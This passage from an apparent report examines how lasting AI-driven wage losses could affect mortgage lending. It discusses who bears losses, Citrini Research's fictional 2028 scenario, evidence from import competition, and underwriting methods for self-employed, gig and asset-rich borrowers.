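| Owned or guaranteed by Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, ratio of 80% or less | Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, and investors who have taken on part of the risk | Probably the Treasury, if the company ran out of capital |
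| Owned or guaranteed by Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, ratio above 80% | Usually a private mortgage insurer, up to a limit | Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac |
| Insured by the FHA | The FHA's insurance fund | The Treasury |
| Kept by a bank | The bank's shareholders | Its creditors and the deposit insurance fund, if it fails |
| Non-QM loan sold to investors | Holders of the riskiest slices of the deal | Holders of the safer slices |

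If the price of the house securing the $450,000 loan falls by 20%, a sale brings in $376,000 after selling costs. If missed interest and legal fees add $30,000, the loss is $104,000. A private insurer that covers 25% of the loan, a common level at that loan-to-value ratio, pays up to $112,500, which covers the whole loss. If the price fell by 30%, the loss would be $151,000, and Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac would bear the last $38,500.

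The couple's $400,000 loan had a 20% down payment. After a 20% price fall, the loss is $54,000, and no private insurer absorbs any of it before Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac does, because the down payment was large enough that the loan didn't need private insurance. So if AI mainly hurt well-paid borrowers with good credit and large down payments, private insurers would cover a smaller share of the losses. Banks would bear the losses on some of the largest loans, because they keep many mortgages that are too big for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy. Anderson and Kogler point out that the occupations most exposed to AI cluster in the cities where high-balance prime mortgages are most common.

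The last crisis showed how these layers fail. Three private mortgage insurers stopped writing new business and delayed part of their claim payments. The Treasury put about $190 billion into Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which later paid back more than that in dividends, and the FHA drew $1.7 billion from the Treasury in 2013. The companies that collect mortgage payments would also face a cash problem before any final loss, because they generally have to keep paying investors for a time when borrowers miss payments. Milliman's *Mortgage market and housing trends* (2026) puts the first-quarter delinquency rate at 4.5% for loans backed by Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and Ginnie Mae, the agency behind most FHA securities.

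Large banks look able to survive a shock of this size. In its 2025 stress test, the Federal Reserve assumed that unemployment would reach 10% and house prices would fall by 33%, and all 22 banks tested stayed above their minimum capital. But the scenario was a deep recession followed by a recovery, and a lasting wage loss could cost banks more at the same unemployment rate.

### Citrini Research's 2028 memo

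The best-known version of the chain is fictional. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), which the investment research firm Citrini Research published in February with Alap Shah, is written as a memo dated June 30, 2028. Citrini calls it "a scenario, not a prediction." In the memo, US unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500 share index is 38% below its October 2026 peak. Companies replace office workers with AI and spend the savings on more AI, the workers spend less, and businesses that sell to them cut more jobs. A product manager who earned $180,000 now drives for Uber for $45,000. Labor's share of national income falls from 56% to 46% in four years, which would cut total wages by 18% if national income were unchanged.

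The next question in the scenario is whether prime mortgages are still "money good", meaning investors can count on full repayment. The borrowers in trouble have credit scores of 780 and put 20% down. Before 2008, lenders made loans that were bad from the start, but here "the loans were good on day one" and the borrowers' prospects changed afterwards. Households stay current at first by drawing on home equity lines, retirement accounts and credit cards. Delinquencies then climb in San Francisco, Seattle, Manhattan and Austin, while the national average stays within its historical range.

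Citrini Research's 2028 scenario stops short of a mortgage crisis. In it, house prices have fallen 11% in a year in San Francisco, 9% in Seattle and 8% in Austin. After an 11% fall, the couple's house would sell for $445,000, leaving $418,300 after costs, which is enough to repay their $400,000 loan. Most borrowers who had put 20% down could therefore still sell and repay their loans. Mortgage delinquencies remain well below 2008 levels, and the memo presents a mortgage crisis later that year as a risk.

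The memo is less convincing on history. It attributes past US mortgage crises to reckless lending, interest rate shocks, or the collapse of a single industry in one region, such as Texas oil in the 1980s, and concludes that none of these applies. The Texas case seems closer than the memo suggests, since many of those borrowers also had sound loans until their industry failed. The difference is that this fall in income would affect office workers in most large cities.

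The actual unemployment rate of 4.0% in November 2026 is consistent with the memo, in which job openings also shrink in late 2026 before the unemployment rate changes much.

### Replies and sources of resilience

The essay got far more attention than thought exercises usually do. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that it might have helped cause that week's fall in share prices. Frank Flight of Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, wrote the most detailed reply, which Lichtenberg summarizes in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (2026).

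Flight's reply is partly about how fast AI could spread. New technology usually spreads slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and replacing office workers would take far more computing power than companies now use. If that demand made computing more expensive than people for some tasks, companies would keep people doing them. He also noted that job postings for software engineers had risen 11% in a year and that daily use of AI at work was stable. Those figures are from early 2026. The payroll data through June show that employment of the youngest workers in exposed jobs kept falling behind.

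He argues that higher productivity raises total income. Companies that produce more cheaply either cut prices, which leaves customers with more to spend, or earn higher profits, which someone reinvests, spends or pays in tax. Total demand can collapse only if labor income collapses and the owners of capital spend almost nothing.

This is a good answer to the claim that the whole economy would spiral downward, but it has little bearing on mortgages. If a laid-off programmer's salary becomes a shareholder's dividend, national income stays the same, but the programmer still owes $2,528 a month. Lichtenberg also reports a historical objection based on "Engels' pause," a period of British industrialization when output per person rose while wages stagnated. Allen, the economic historian who named it, thinks Britain and the US have been in another since the early 1970s. Such a pause would hurt borrowers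 less than mass layoffs.

Gains to other workers would protect lenders mainly through house prices. Suppose a tenth of workers lose 40% of their pay and everyone else gets a 5% raise. If they all earned the same before, total wages rise by 0.5% (0.9 × 5% − 0.1 × 40%). Buyers as a group can pay as much for houses as before, so workers whose pay fell can sell to those whose pay rose. This works only if the workers who got raises want to live where the others are selling.

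Households with low fixed rates can also keep paying longer after losing income. If the couple had borrowed their $400,000 at 3%, their payment would be $1,686 instead of $2,528. After losing the larger salary, they would be short by $2,286 a month instead of $3,128, and their savings would last six and a half months instead of just under five. A later rate cut wouldn't help them, since their rate would already be lower than the new one. It would also do little for a laid-off owner at 6.5%, who would need to show income to refinance.

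The Pew Charitable Trusts reports that the average new mortgage borrower's credit score is 29 points above the average consumer's, and that the market is less risky than in the mid-1990s. Home equity is a better safeguard than a high score, because it protects the lender whatever the reason for the default.

Public transfers would probably matter most. Unemployment reached 14.8% in April 2020, far above the figure in Citrini Research's memo, but no wave of foreclosures or fall in house prices followed. Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits, about $2,600 a month, which would have covered five sixths of the couple's shortfall. Lenders also let many borrowers pause their payments, and mortgage rates fell to record lows. But the supplement lasted only four months, and most of the jobs came back. Covering the couple's full shortfall permanently would cost $37,536 a year, or about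 $37.5 billion for every million households like theirs.

### What central banks said in 2026

Central banks have mostly discussed dangers from AI other than its effect on jobs. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr did address jobs in September, saying that he saw no material effect of AI on the labor market yet but that governments and businesses should prepare for one (Campbell, 2026, *Barr*). In November, 87% of the contacts the Fed surveyed for its Financial Stability Report named AI as a risk, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). They worried about cyberattacks, complicated financing for AI companies, and a slowdown in AI earnings that could drag down share prices. Barr was also concerned about automated trading and about AI agents acting in customers' bank accounts without permission.

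The Fed was fairly calm about households. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese news summary of the same report, says that household debt was below its historical median relative to national income, that households were well able to service it, and that most homeowners had substantial equity. Car loan delinquencies, however, were well above their historical median. House prices had barely changed after inflation but were still high relative to rents, so they have some room to fall.

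The summary of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 26, 2026) describes British households as resilient overall, though it finds that higher interest rates and living costs are eroding the financial headroom of some. Its warnings about AI concern how the boom is financed, links between financial firms, and cyber risk. It also reports that investors expect higher policy rates, which suggests that central banks may not always be free to cut rates when borrowers need it.

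Many of these warnings are about AI earning less than investors hope. An essay by the economist Jason Furman in November 2026 is also about a collapse in AI investment. That would eliminate jobs in construction and technology and reduce household wealth, but it would look much like earlier investment busts, and the workers' skills would keep their value. A lasting loss of wages would instead require AI to work so well that companies no longer needed many of their employees. A bank could pass a stress test based on an AI investment bust and still learn little about how it would fare if AI took its borrowers' jobs.

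### Import competition as a test

The closest historical parallel is the experience of American manufacturing regions after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. *Import Competition and Household Debt* (Barrot, Loualiche and colleagues, 2022) used debts and payments from a 5% sample of US credit records to compare regions whose industries made goods that were cheap to ship, and so faced more Chinese competition, with regions whose goods cost more to ship.

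Exposed regions had higher unemployment and weaker income growth, but their residents borrowed more. Household debt more than doubled in both exposed and less exposed regions between 1999 and 2007, and it grew 20 percentage points more in the most exposed fifth. Most of the extra debt came from homeowners borrowing against the rising value of their homes. A region one standard deviation more exposed than average lost about $2,100 of income per person over the period and added $470 to $950 of debt, so borrowing replaced about 22% to 45% of the lost income.

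Barrot and colleagues explain this with a textbook model in which people borrow to get through a temporary loss and cut their spending after a permanent one. In the model, a household that can borrow freely adds

new debt = (1 − ρ) / (1 − βρ) × (usual income − actual income)

in a year. Here ρ is the share of the income gap that remains a year later, and β is the weight the household gives to next year relative to this one, say 0.96. If the larger earner's pay falls from $6,000 to $3,500 a month, the gap is $30,000 a year. A couple who expect half of it to close each year borrow about $28,800 in the first year. If they expect 99% of it to remain, they borrow about $6,000 and cut their spending by the rest.

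In surveys, people in the exposed regions consistently underestimated how long unemployment caused by imports would last, so they seem to have borrowed as though the loss of income were temporary.

House prices in the 2000s did not simply follow local wages. Barrot and colleagues found no correlation between a region's exposure to imports and its house price growth. Prices rose in many places where wages were weak because a national credit boom was pushing them up. Home equity borrowing rose with exposure to imports only where house prices had climbed strongly.

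The damage came after 2007, when the national housing market fell. Imports kept growing and incomes in the exposed regions stayed weak, but people could no longer borrow against their homes. Between 2007 and 2011, residents of those regions had larger drops in credit scores and were more likely to fall behind on their mortgages or lose their homes. Outcomes were worst where it is hard to build new houses, which is also where prices and debts had risen most. Lost income did much more harm when house prices were falling than it had when they were rising.

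A regional test could understate the effects of a national shock. Laid-off workers could move to places that were hiring, and lenders could cover local losses with profits from elsewhere without tightening credit for everyone. The method also compares regions with each other, so it can't detect harm that spread evenly across the country. The $2,100 loss was also small. Spread over eight years, it is about $260 a year, or 0.7% of the $37,500 that Barrot and colleagues use as typical income, so extrapolating from it to a cut of 10% or 20% is risky.

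Other differences suggest that the test overstates the risk. The Fed would cut interest rates in a national slump, which it would not do for one factory region, and Congress would be more likely to pay for large transfers. Lenders also ask for more proof of income than they did before 2008, so a programmer who lost her job today would take on less mortgage debt than the factory workers did, though she would run out of cash sooner.

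Barrot and colleagues cite earlier research which found that better-educated and better-paid workers who lost their jobs to imports usually moved to another industry, which helped them keep up their incomes. Many of the borrowers now exposed to AI have degrees and savings, and they might do the same. But changing industries won't bring back their old salaries if AI can do the same work there too.

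## Lending to self-employed and gig workers

People who run a small business or drive for Uber have no steady wage to show a lender, yet many of them get and repay loans. If AI made salaries less reliable, lenders would probably start by extending the methods they already use for these borrowers.

### How a lender counts business income

Fannie Mae treats anyone who owns at least 25% of a business as self-employed. Its *Underwriting Factors and Documentation for a Self-Employed Borrower* (2023) generally requires a two-year record of earnings, usually from signed tax returns. One year of returns is enough if the business is at least five years old and the borrower has owned at least 25% of it throughout. The lender then decides how much of the income is stable enough to count, usually by averaging it.

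Suppose a freelance architect made $140,000 the year before last and $100,000 last year. Her average income is $120,000 a year, or $10,000 a month. If she had the example couple's debt payments of $3,628 a month, her debt-to-income ratio would be 36.3%. But her income is falling, so the average may overstate what she will earn. A lender that believes her income has settled at the lower level will count $100,000, which gives a ratio of 43.5%. A lender that thinks her income is still falling may count none of it, and she would need some other income to qualify. If her income had instead risen from $100,000 to $140,000, most lenders would have used the $120,000 average.

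Two tax returns are not enough to tell whether a strict lender is right to reject a self-employed borrower. If she makes $60,000 next year, her debt payments will take 73% of her income. If she makes $140,000, the lender will have turned away a good customer.

Fannie Mae also requires the lender to consider demand for what the borrower's business sells, and to use its knowledge of similar businesses to judge whether the income is stable. It has no similar requirement for wages, so a freelance programmer may have to convince a lender that freelancers like them are still in demand when a salaried programmer wouldn't.

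The income on a self-employed applicant's tax returns can be out of date. If an architect applies in September 2026 with her 2024 and 2025 returns, the income they report is on average 20 months old. Fannie Mae's *Analyzing Profit and Loss Statements* (2009) does not require a year-to-date profit and loss statement from most businesses. In 2020, when many firms had lost their customers within weeks, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac temporarily required one from self-employed applicants.

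The rules are hardest on people who have just become self-employed. A borrower with less than two years in business needs a tax return covering twelve full months of self-employment, plus evidence of having previously earned at least as much in similar work. Someone who loses a job and starts freelancing in July 2026 will not have such a return until early 2028. Her existing mortgage stays in place, but she would find it hard to refinance it or get a new one.

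### Why tax returns understate what people can pay

Business owners pay tax on what is left after expenses, so they have good reason to claim every deduction they can. Suppose a photographer takes in $150,000 and deducts $50,000, leaving a taxable profit of $100,000. The deductions are $30,000 for travel, assistants and software, $15,000 for depreciation, and $5,000 for a home office. The lender adds back the depreciation because it spreads the cost of equipment over several years, so no cash leaves the business when she claims it. It also adds back the home office deduction because the debt-to-income ratio already includes her housing costs. The lender then counts her income as $120,000.

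The lender won't add a freelancer's travel or software deductions back to her income, even if some of that money went on things she would have bought anyway. With a 45% debt-to-income limit and a 6.5% rate on a 30-year mortgage, every $1,000 a month of lost income reduces the maximum loan by about $71,000. At a combined tax rate of 35%, a freelancer who deducts $12,000 a year for a car and a phone might save $4,200 in tax and lose $71,000 of borrowing power.

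Partnerships present the opposite problem, because their tax forms can show a partner earning income that the business never paid out. The lender then has to check that the business could pay it without running short of cash.

### Who gets refused

The US has little good data on how often lenders deny self-employed applicants. Lenders denied 15.1% of the mortgage applications they decided in 2024, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Failing the Threshold*, but the federal data behind that figure don't record whether an applicant was self-employed.

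Survey evidence suggests that self-employed people in Britain are more likely than employees to have been refused a mortgage. MoneyAge's *Self-employed twice as likely to experience mortgage rejection* reports a specialist lender's survey of 2,002 adults, in which 23% of self-employed people said a lender had refused them a mortgage at some time, against 12% of employees. Tuahene (2025), in *Fewer self-employed applicants face mortgage rejection but barriers persist*, reports another lender's survey, in which the self-employed most often attributed their rejection to a weak credit score (34%), an uncertain income (30%) or irregular work (28%), and 79% said they had never missed a payment. Both lenders sell mortgages to people whom other lenders refuse. Neither survey compares applicants with similar finances, so the figures don't show how much of the gap comes from self-employment itself.

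Self-employed people are also underrepresented among British mortgage borrowers. About 6% of mortgage sales include a self-employed borrower, according to Simmons & Simmons' *CP26/18*, a law firm's summary of an FCA consultation, while roughly one British worker in eight is self-employed. The consultation itself, the FCA's *CP26/18* (2026), proposes making it easier to lend to people with variable incomes. PwC explains that the regulator would expand its guidance on what counts as evidence of irregular income. The FCA would also make clear that lenders may agree to payments that aren't monthly, such as quarterly ones. This would help a builder whose clients pay late, but not one who no longer has any clients.

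### Loans on the borrower's word

Before 2008, American lenders avoided the paperwork problem by offering low-documentation loans, in which the borrower stated an income and the lender did not check it. The sensible purpose was to spare self-employed borrowers onerous paperwork. *Credit Rationing, Income Exaggeration, and Adverse Selection in the Mortgage Market* (Ambrose, Conklin and Yoshida, 2015) reports that some lenders wanted a written explanation for every deposit over the past year, so a business with two transactions a week would have had to write more than a hundred.

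Wage earners soon used low-documentation loans too, although they could easily have shown a pay stub. Ambrose and colleagues studied 458,872 loans that New Century, a large lender to people with weak credit, made through brokers between 1998 and 2005. About 79% of self-employed borrowers took low-documentation loans, against 30% of wage earners. But wage earners took about 59% of all the low-documentation loans, because there were almost four times as many of them.

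British lenders used to offer self-certified mortgages, for which borrowers declared their income without proof. Lenders also skipped the income check for many ordinary applicants with good credit and large deposits. The Financial Services Authority, then the regulator, found that lenders had not verified income on nearly half of new mortgages in the years around the financial crisis. Rules that took effect in April 2014 ended both practices by making lenders verify every applicant's income. In the US, the ability-to-repay rule did much the same.

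### Irregular income and unverified income

Low-documentation loans performed badly, which could mean that irregular earners are bad risks or that unchecked claims are unreliable. Two studies of loan files can distinguish between these explanations.

Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil (2014), in *Liar's Loan?*, examined all 721,767 loans that one large American mortgage bank made between January 2004 and February 2008. About 70% were low-documentation loans. By January 2009 these were 5 to 10 percentage points more likely to be delinquent than fully documented loans sold through the same channel. Credit scores, down payments and other recorded facts explained almost none of the gap, because they were just as good for the low-documentation borrowers.

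The researchers then estimated how much of the stated income was invented. They measured how income varied with credit score, age, sex, race, neighborhood and year among wage earners who had documented their pay, and used the result to predict the income of those who had stated their pay without documenting it. Stated income exceeded the prediction by 28.7% on average and by 20% at the median.

The prediction is rough, since those characteristics explained only about 7% of the variation in income. The estimate also assumes that people who avoided showing pay slips didn't earn more than similar people who showed them. This is plausible because a high earner with proof could usually get better terms. Repayment patterns also support the assumption. Borrowers with higher incomes were less likely to fall behind on fully documented loans, but borrowers who stated higher incomes on low-documentation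 loans sold by brokers were more likely to fall behind, probably because some of that income didn't exist. Jiang and colleagues estimate that overstated income could account for about half of the extra delinquency.

They left the self-employed out of the income estimate, but Ambrose and colleagues included them. In the New Century loans, default means falling at least 60 days behind within two years:

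| | Self-employed | Wage earners |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in default rate with a low-documentation loan | 0.53 points | 1.24 points |
| Increase relative to the average default rate | 10% | 26% |
| Estimated overstatement of income on those loans | None detectable | 7% to 13% |

The pattern was similar within job titles. Among wage earners who called themselves managers, those with low-documentation loans reported an income of $6,720 a month, compared with $5,563 for those who had to prove their income.

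Ambrose and colleagues attribute the difference to what each group had to lose. A wage earner who damaged his credit record could still get a fully documented loan, but a self-employed borrower often could not, and New Century denied stated-income loans to people who had recently missed payments. In July 2006 a borrower with a good payment record and a credit score of 660 could get a stated-income loan for 85% of a home's value at 8.2%. If the same borrower had been 60 days late on a payment, New Century would not make that loan at any price. The study's main weakness is that its payment records end in early 2007, before house prices had fallen far.

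Irregular income raised delinquency much less than unverified income did. In Jiang and colleagues' data, self-employment added between zero and about two percentage points to the chance of delinquency, depending on the type of loan, when other characteristics were the same. Low documentation added 9.4 points. The bank's interest rates did not adequately reflect either risk. Self-employed borrowers paid between 0.01 and 0.03 percentage points more in interest, and low-documentation borrowers with fixed rates paid about 0.24 points more, or $46 a month on a typical loan.

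This is mildly encouraging for a world of unreliable wages. If lenders kept checking income, borrowers whose pay fluctuated would probably not default much more often than employees do today. But nearly all of these self-employed borrowers had incomes that varied around a level their customers continued to support, and Hurlin and Pérignon are worried about a different case.

### Bank-statement loans

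Ambrose and colleagues feared that the ability-to-repay rule would shut self-employed people out of the mortgage market. Lenders partly addressed this with bank-statement loans, in which they review 12 or 24 months of statements and count the average deposits, less an allowance for business costs, as income. The statements come from a bank, so the lender isn't relying on the borrower's word.

Lenders often guess the allowance for business costs. Suppose a consultant's business account takes in $240,000 a year and the lender assumes that half goes on costs, so it counts $120,000 as income. If her costs are actually 70% of receipts, she keeps $72,000, and the lender has overstated her income by two thirds.

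Most of these loans are non-QM, and they generally cost more than a standard mortgage. At 7.5% instead of 6.5%, the payment on $400,000 would be $269 a month higher.

Non-QM loans have performed reasonably well. *Non-QM Default Study* (2025), from the credit rating agency KBRA, covers more than 475,000 of them bundled into securities since 2015. About 3.8% had defaulted. Loans with alternative documentation, including bank statements, defaulted 12.9% more often than fully documented ones (for example, 4.5% rather than 4%). Credit scores mattered far more. Nearly 10% of borrowers with scores below 660 defaulted, compared with under 2% of those above 760.

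KBRA's *Non-QM RMBS Default Study* (2025) reports a default rate of 3.2% for self-employed borrowers and 1.8% for wage earners. KBRA warns that part of the gap reflects the kinds of loans self-employed borrowers take. Loans with a single borrower had a default rate of 3.4%, against 1.8% for loans with two, so having a second borrower seems to be associated with about as large a reduction in defaults as earning a wage.

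The gap widened over the following year. dv01, a company that tracks securitized loans, counts a loan as "impaired" if it is, roughly, at least a month behind or otherwise in trouble. In dv01's *Performance Report* (2026) for April, the impaired share of bank-statement loans and loans based on an accountant's letter or profit statement had risen by more than 1.7 percentage points since summer 2025, while the share for fully documented loans had barely changed. Later data revisions put overall impairments, but not the gap between the groups, below their 2025 levels. In July, dv01 found that the impaired share was more than 3.5 points higher for self-employed borrowers than for borrowers with full documentation.

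dv01 raises the possibility that inflation and energy prices have squeezed people with variable incomes, without claiming to have shown it. If so, the national unemployment rate would miss it, because a freelancer with half her usual work still counts as employed. The same blind spot would affect a lender watching unemployment for the first signs of harm from AI.

Defaults have so far cost investors almost nothing. Of 16,757 defaults in KBRA's first study, just over 300 ended in a forced sale with a meaningful loss, which averaged 26.5%. Most of the others ended without such a loss, helped by a decade of mostly rising house prices. RiskSpan now projects that investors will lose 1.8% of the balance on defaulted non-QM loans, down from 12.6% in the previous version of its model, but a fall in house prices could push losses back up.

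### Gig earnings

Lenders treat most gig work as self-employment. A platform such as Uber keeps an exact record of what it pays each driver, and data companies can pass that record to a lender if the driver agrees. This makes the income easy to verify, but the record doesn't include the driver's costs.

The product manager in Citrini Research's memo ends up driving for $45,000 a year. If that is before expenses and he drives 30,000 miles for work, the 2025 federal mileage rate of 70 cents lets him deduct $21,000, which leaves $24,000. A mortgage lender can add back the depreciation part of the mileage rate, 33 cents a mile, and count $33,900 as income. With a 45% debt-to-income limit, that would support about $1,270 a month in total debt payments, but only once he had enough of a track record.

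Most evidence on how gig workers repay debt concerns car loans. Buchak (2024), in *Financing the Gig Economy*, found that car purchases, car loans and employment rose when ride-hailing companies entered a city. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, interviewed him and reported that delinquency rates did not change.

Gig work also helps people who lose other jobs. *Gig-Labor* compared laid-off workers before and after Uber arrived in their area, and those who had a car with those who didn't. Workers who could drive for Uber were less likely to claim unemployment benefits, borrowed less and missed fewer payments.

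Ride-hailing work can cushion the loss of a wage because few people need it at any one time. If twice as many people drove and riders took the same number of trips, each driver would earn about half as much. After mass layoffs, riders would probably take fewer trips too.

### Reading the bank account

Cash-flow underwriting applies the idea behind bank-statement loans to any borrower, usually with software that reads the account directly. Suppose two people each earn $5,000 a month and have the same credit score. One ends most months with $900 in the account and the other with $40 and an overdraft fee. That difference is a good indicator of who could get through a bad month, but pay slips and credit reports don't show it.

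FinRegLab, a nonprofit that tests financial technology, has run the main independent studies of cash-flow data in underwriting. Its first concluded that cash-flow measures held "substantial promise" for predicting credit risk, alone or combined with credit scores, as PaymentsJournal's *Creditworthiness Can Be Predicted by Cash Flow Data, New Study Shows* reports. FinRegLab's *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (2025) compared adding cash-flow data with replacing older statistical models with machine learning. Both made predictions more accurate, but machine learning helped more, and combining the two worked best. The researchers caution that their data made it hard to measure the benefit for people with little or no credit history, who probably have the most to gain.

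The evidence for small firms is similar. FinRegLab (2025) analyzed more than 38,000 loans from two online lenders and found that bank-account data was especially useful for judging new and cash-poor businesses.

These tests measure how well a model ranks borrowers, but a model that ranks them well can still be badly wrong about how many will default. Suppose a model predicts default rates of 1%, 2% and 4% for three groups, and a broad fall in income triples the actual rates to 3%, 6% and 12%. The ranking is still correct, but a lender that priced loans for the predicted rates will lose money on all three groups. SME Finance Forum's *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* reports that the consumer study used accounts opened in 2018 and 2019. Unemployment was then about 4% or lower, so the study offers little guidance on lending to people whose industry is shrinking.

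### When the average itself is falling

Averaging works because good and bad months cancel out. If the architect's income varies by about $2,000 from month to month (one standard deviation), a 24-month average will typically be within about $408 of the true level ($2,000 divided by the square root of 24). Because this is individual income risk, errors also cancel out across borrowers, and over 1,000 loans the average error shrinks to about $13 per borrower.

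Now suppose that her income, and everyone else's in her line of work, is also falling by $100 a month, and has reached $8,000 on the day she applies. That is a steep decline, chosen for round numbers. An average of past income is too high by $100 for each month of its average age:

| Evidence | Average age | Error from the decline | Typical error from monthly swings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years of tax returns, in September | 20 months | +$2,000 | ±$408 |
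| Last 12 months of bank statements | 6 months | +$600 | ±$577 |
| Last 3 months of bank statements | 1.5 months | +$150 | ±$1,155 |

The decline causes an error in the same direction for every borrower, so a lender with 1,000 such borrowers has overstated each one's income by $2,000.

More recent data would help a lot with this part of the problem. A lender that used the last three months would overstate her income by about 2% instead of 25%, but its estimate would be much noisier. A large lender could tolerate that noise, while an applicant who had just had a slow quarter could be badly hurt by it. The lender could also average over a longer period and correct for the trend, if it had enough data to tell a trend from a temporary drop.

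Even a perfect measure of today's income would leave the larger part of the problem, because bank statements don't show what she will earn later. At $8,000 a month, her debt payments of $3,628 take 45.4% of her income, which a lender might accept. If the decline continues, she will earn $4,400 a month three years later, and the same payments will take 82% of it.

The lender could assume the decline will go on and refuse her, as the strict lender did earlier. This is sensible when a single business is failing. But in a broad decline nearly every applicant in the field would have falling income, so lenders using this rule would refuse most of them at once, and people who needed to sell their homes would have fewer buyers. Comparing applicants with similar businesses could instead make a lender too lenient, because a firm that is shrinking as fast as its rivals looks normal.

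The pandemic gave a brief preview of how this lending might cope with unreliable income. Many lenders that made non-qualified mortgage (non-QM) loans stopped lending in March 2020, and KBRA found that annual default rates on these loans, generally below 2%, jumped that year. Lenders had not predicted the fall in income from borrowers' bank statements, and losses stayed small because house prices rose and most of the borrowers' customers came back.

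Shorter loans narrow the gap when the amounts are small. A lender that makes a one-year loan of $10,000 and watches the borrower's account is unlikely to misjudge her income by much before she repays, and it can decline to lend again. A house costs too much to pay off that quickly. Repaying $400,000 over five years at 6.5% would take $7,826 a month.

The alternative is a loan that the borrower repays over thirty years but must renew every five, as is common in Canada. The lender can recheck the borrower's income at each renewal, but after five years she would still owe about $374,400. If her income had fallen too far to qualify, the lender would have to either refuse to renew, forcing her to sell the house, or renew the loan on an income it would reject from a new applicant.

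## Lending against assets, capital income or public transfers

A lender that reads a borrower's bank statements still has to guess what the borrower will earn in later years. It can avoid much of that guesswork by basing the loan on assets such as savings, shares and home equity, or on income that doesn't come from work, such as rent or a government benefit. Retirees already borrow this way, and a lender would probably treat someone who had permanently lost their salary much like a retiree.

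### Counting savings as income

Under a method known as asset depletion, the lender adds up the savings that the borrower can reach, subtracts the cash needed for closing, and divides the rest by a number of months:

counted monthly income = (eligible savings − cash needed for closing) / months.

Lenders can divide a borrower's assets by a set number of months and count the result as monthly income in the debt-to-income ratio. A smaller divisor produces a higher qualifying income. Fannie Mae's *Employment Related Assets as Qualifying Income* (2026) uses the length of the loan, which is 360 months for a 30-year mortgage. Freddie Mac used 240 until August 2026, when it cut the divisor to 180. Lenders may use the new figure now and must use it for loans that settle on or after February 3, 2027.

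| Divisor | What $900,000 counts as | Savings that match the couple's $10,000 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 360 (Fannie Mae, 30-year loan) | $2,500 a month | $3.6 million |
| 240 (Freddie Mac, old) | $3,750 a month | $2.4 million |
| 180 (Freddie Mac, new) | $5,000 a month | $1.8 million |

The example couple could qualify with less than $10,000 a month, because at a 45% limit their $3,628 of monthly debt payments requires an income of $8,062. If the larger earner lost their job, the couple would need savings that counted as $4,062 a month on top of the remaining salary. That would take about $731,000 at Freddie Mac or $1.46 million at Fannie Mae, and either sum would pay for the whole house. Asset depletion therefore mostly helps people who could manage without the loan but would rather keep their money invested. The couple's $15,000 would not count at Freddie Mac, which requires at least $30,000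 after closing costs.

With a divisor of 360, the savings last as long as the loan even if they earn no return. With 180, they run out halfway through unless they earn about 5.3% a year after tax. In both cases, the borrower doesn't pledge the savings and can spend them the week after closing, so nothing ensures that they go toward the loan.

The two companies also count different kinds of savings. Fannie Mae accepts mainly money that came from a job, such as a retirement account or a severance package, and generally excludes ordinary bank balances, inheritances and the proceeds of a house sale. Freddie Mac accepts ordinary bank and brokerage accounts. Its August bulletin dropped the minimum age of 62 for owners of these accounts, along with an 80% cap on the loan-to-value ratio.

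Freddie Mac's new conditions are awkward for people who have recently lost a job. If a bank balance has fallen by more than 20% over the past year, the lender can't count the account unless the money went into other investments or a retirement account. Someone who started with $100,000 and spent $3,128 a month while looking for work would pass that limit in the seventh month. If the balance has risen by more than 20%, the lender can count only 120% of the earlier balance, with exceptions for events such as selling a house or a business, but not for severance pay. A programmer who had $50,000 a year ago and has since deposited $90,000 of severance could count $60,000, or $333 a month of income. Fannie Mae would count the severance and ignore the rest, which gives $250 a month.

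### Credit lines secured by shares

An investor can also borrow against shares through a securities-backed credit line from a bank or broker. The lender looks mainly at the portfolio and may ask for little proof of income, because it can sell listed shares within days. A laid-off worker with a large portfolio could live on this credit without selling anything or paying capital gains tax.

The lender protects itself with a margin call, a demand for more collateral or quick repayment when the portfolio falls in value. Suppose someone borrows $240,000 against $600,000 of shares, and the lender makes a call whenever the loan exceeds 65% of their value. If share prices fall by 40%, the portfolio is worth $360,000 and the loan is 67% of it. To bring the loan down to 50%, the borrower has to sell $120,000 of shares at the low price. If prices later recover fully, those shares would have been worth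 $200,000, so the call has cost the borrower $80,000. A mortgage lender can't make this demand when the price of a house falls.

Fannie Mae's *Requirements for Certain Assets in DU* (2022) lets a lender leave a loan secured by a retirement account or mutual fund out of the borrower's debt-to-income ratio if the file documents the collateral. A buyer could therefore borrow the down payment against shares without raising that ratio, even though the household still has to pay interest every month.

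### Using the house

Homeowners have three main ways of turning equity into cash without selling, and each depends on wages to a different degree.

A home equity line of credit is secured by the house, but the lender generally wants proof of income at the start. Federal rules also let the lender freeze the line later if the borrower's finances materially worsen or the home's value drops significantly. The CFPB's commentary treats a price fall as significant once it halves the cushion between the credit limit and the owner's equity. With a $500,000 house, a $300,000 mortgage and a $100,000 line, the owner has $200,000 of equity and a $100,000 cushion, so a $50,000 fall in price, or 10%, is enough. An owner who opened the line as insurance against losing a job might find it frozen just after the layoff. Drawing the money early avoids this, but the owner then pays interest on cash that may never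 be needed.

A reverse mortgage needs no monthly payment. The owner borrows against the house and repays when she sells, moves out or dies. The FHA insures most of these loans and requires borrowers to be at least 62, so most workers exposed to AI are far too young for them. Interest accumulates, so at 7% a $200,000 loan grows to about $570,000 in 15 years. If a $500,000 house appreciates by 3% a year over that period, it will be worth $779,000 and the sale will cover the debt. If it is still worth $500,000, the FHA's insurance fund covers the shortfall, because neither the owner nor her heirs owe more than the house is worth. Income still matters because the owner must keep paying property tax and insurance. The Government Accountability Office found that borrower defaults caused 18% of the reverse mortgage terminations in fiscal year 2018, up from 2% in 2014.

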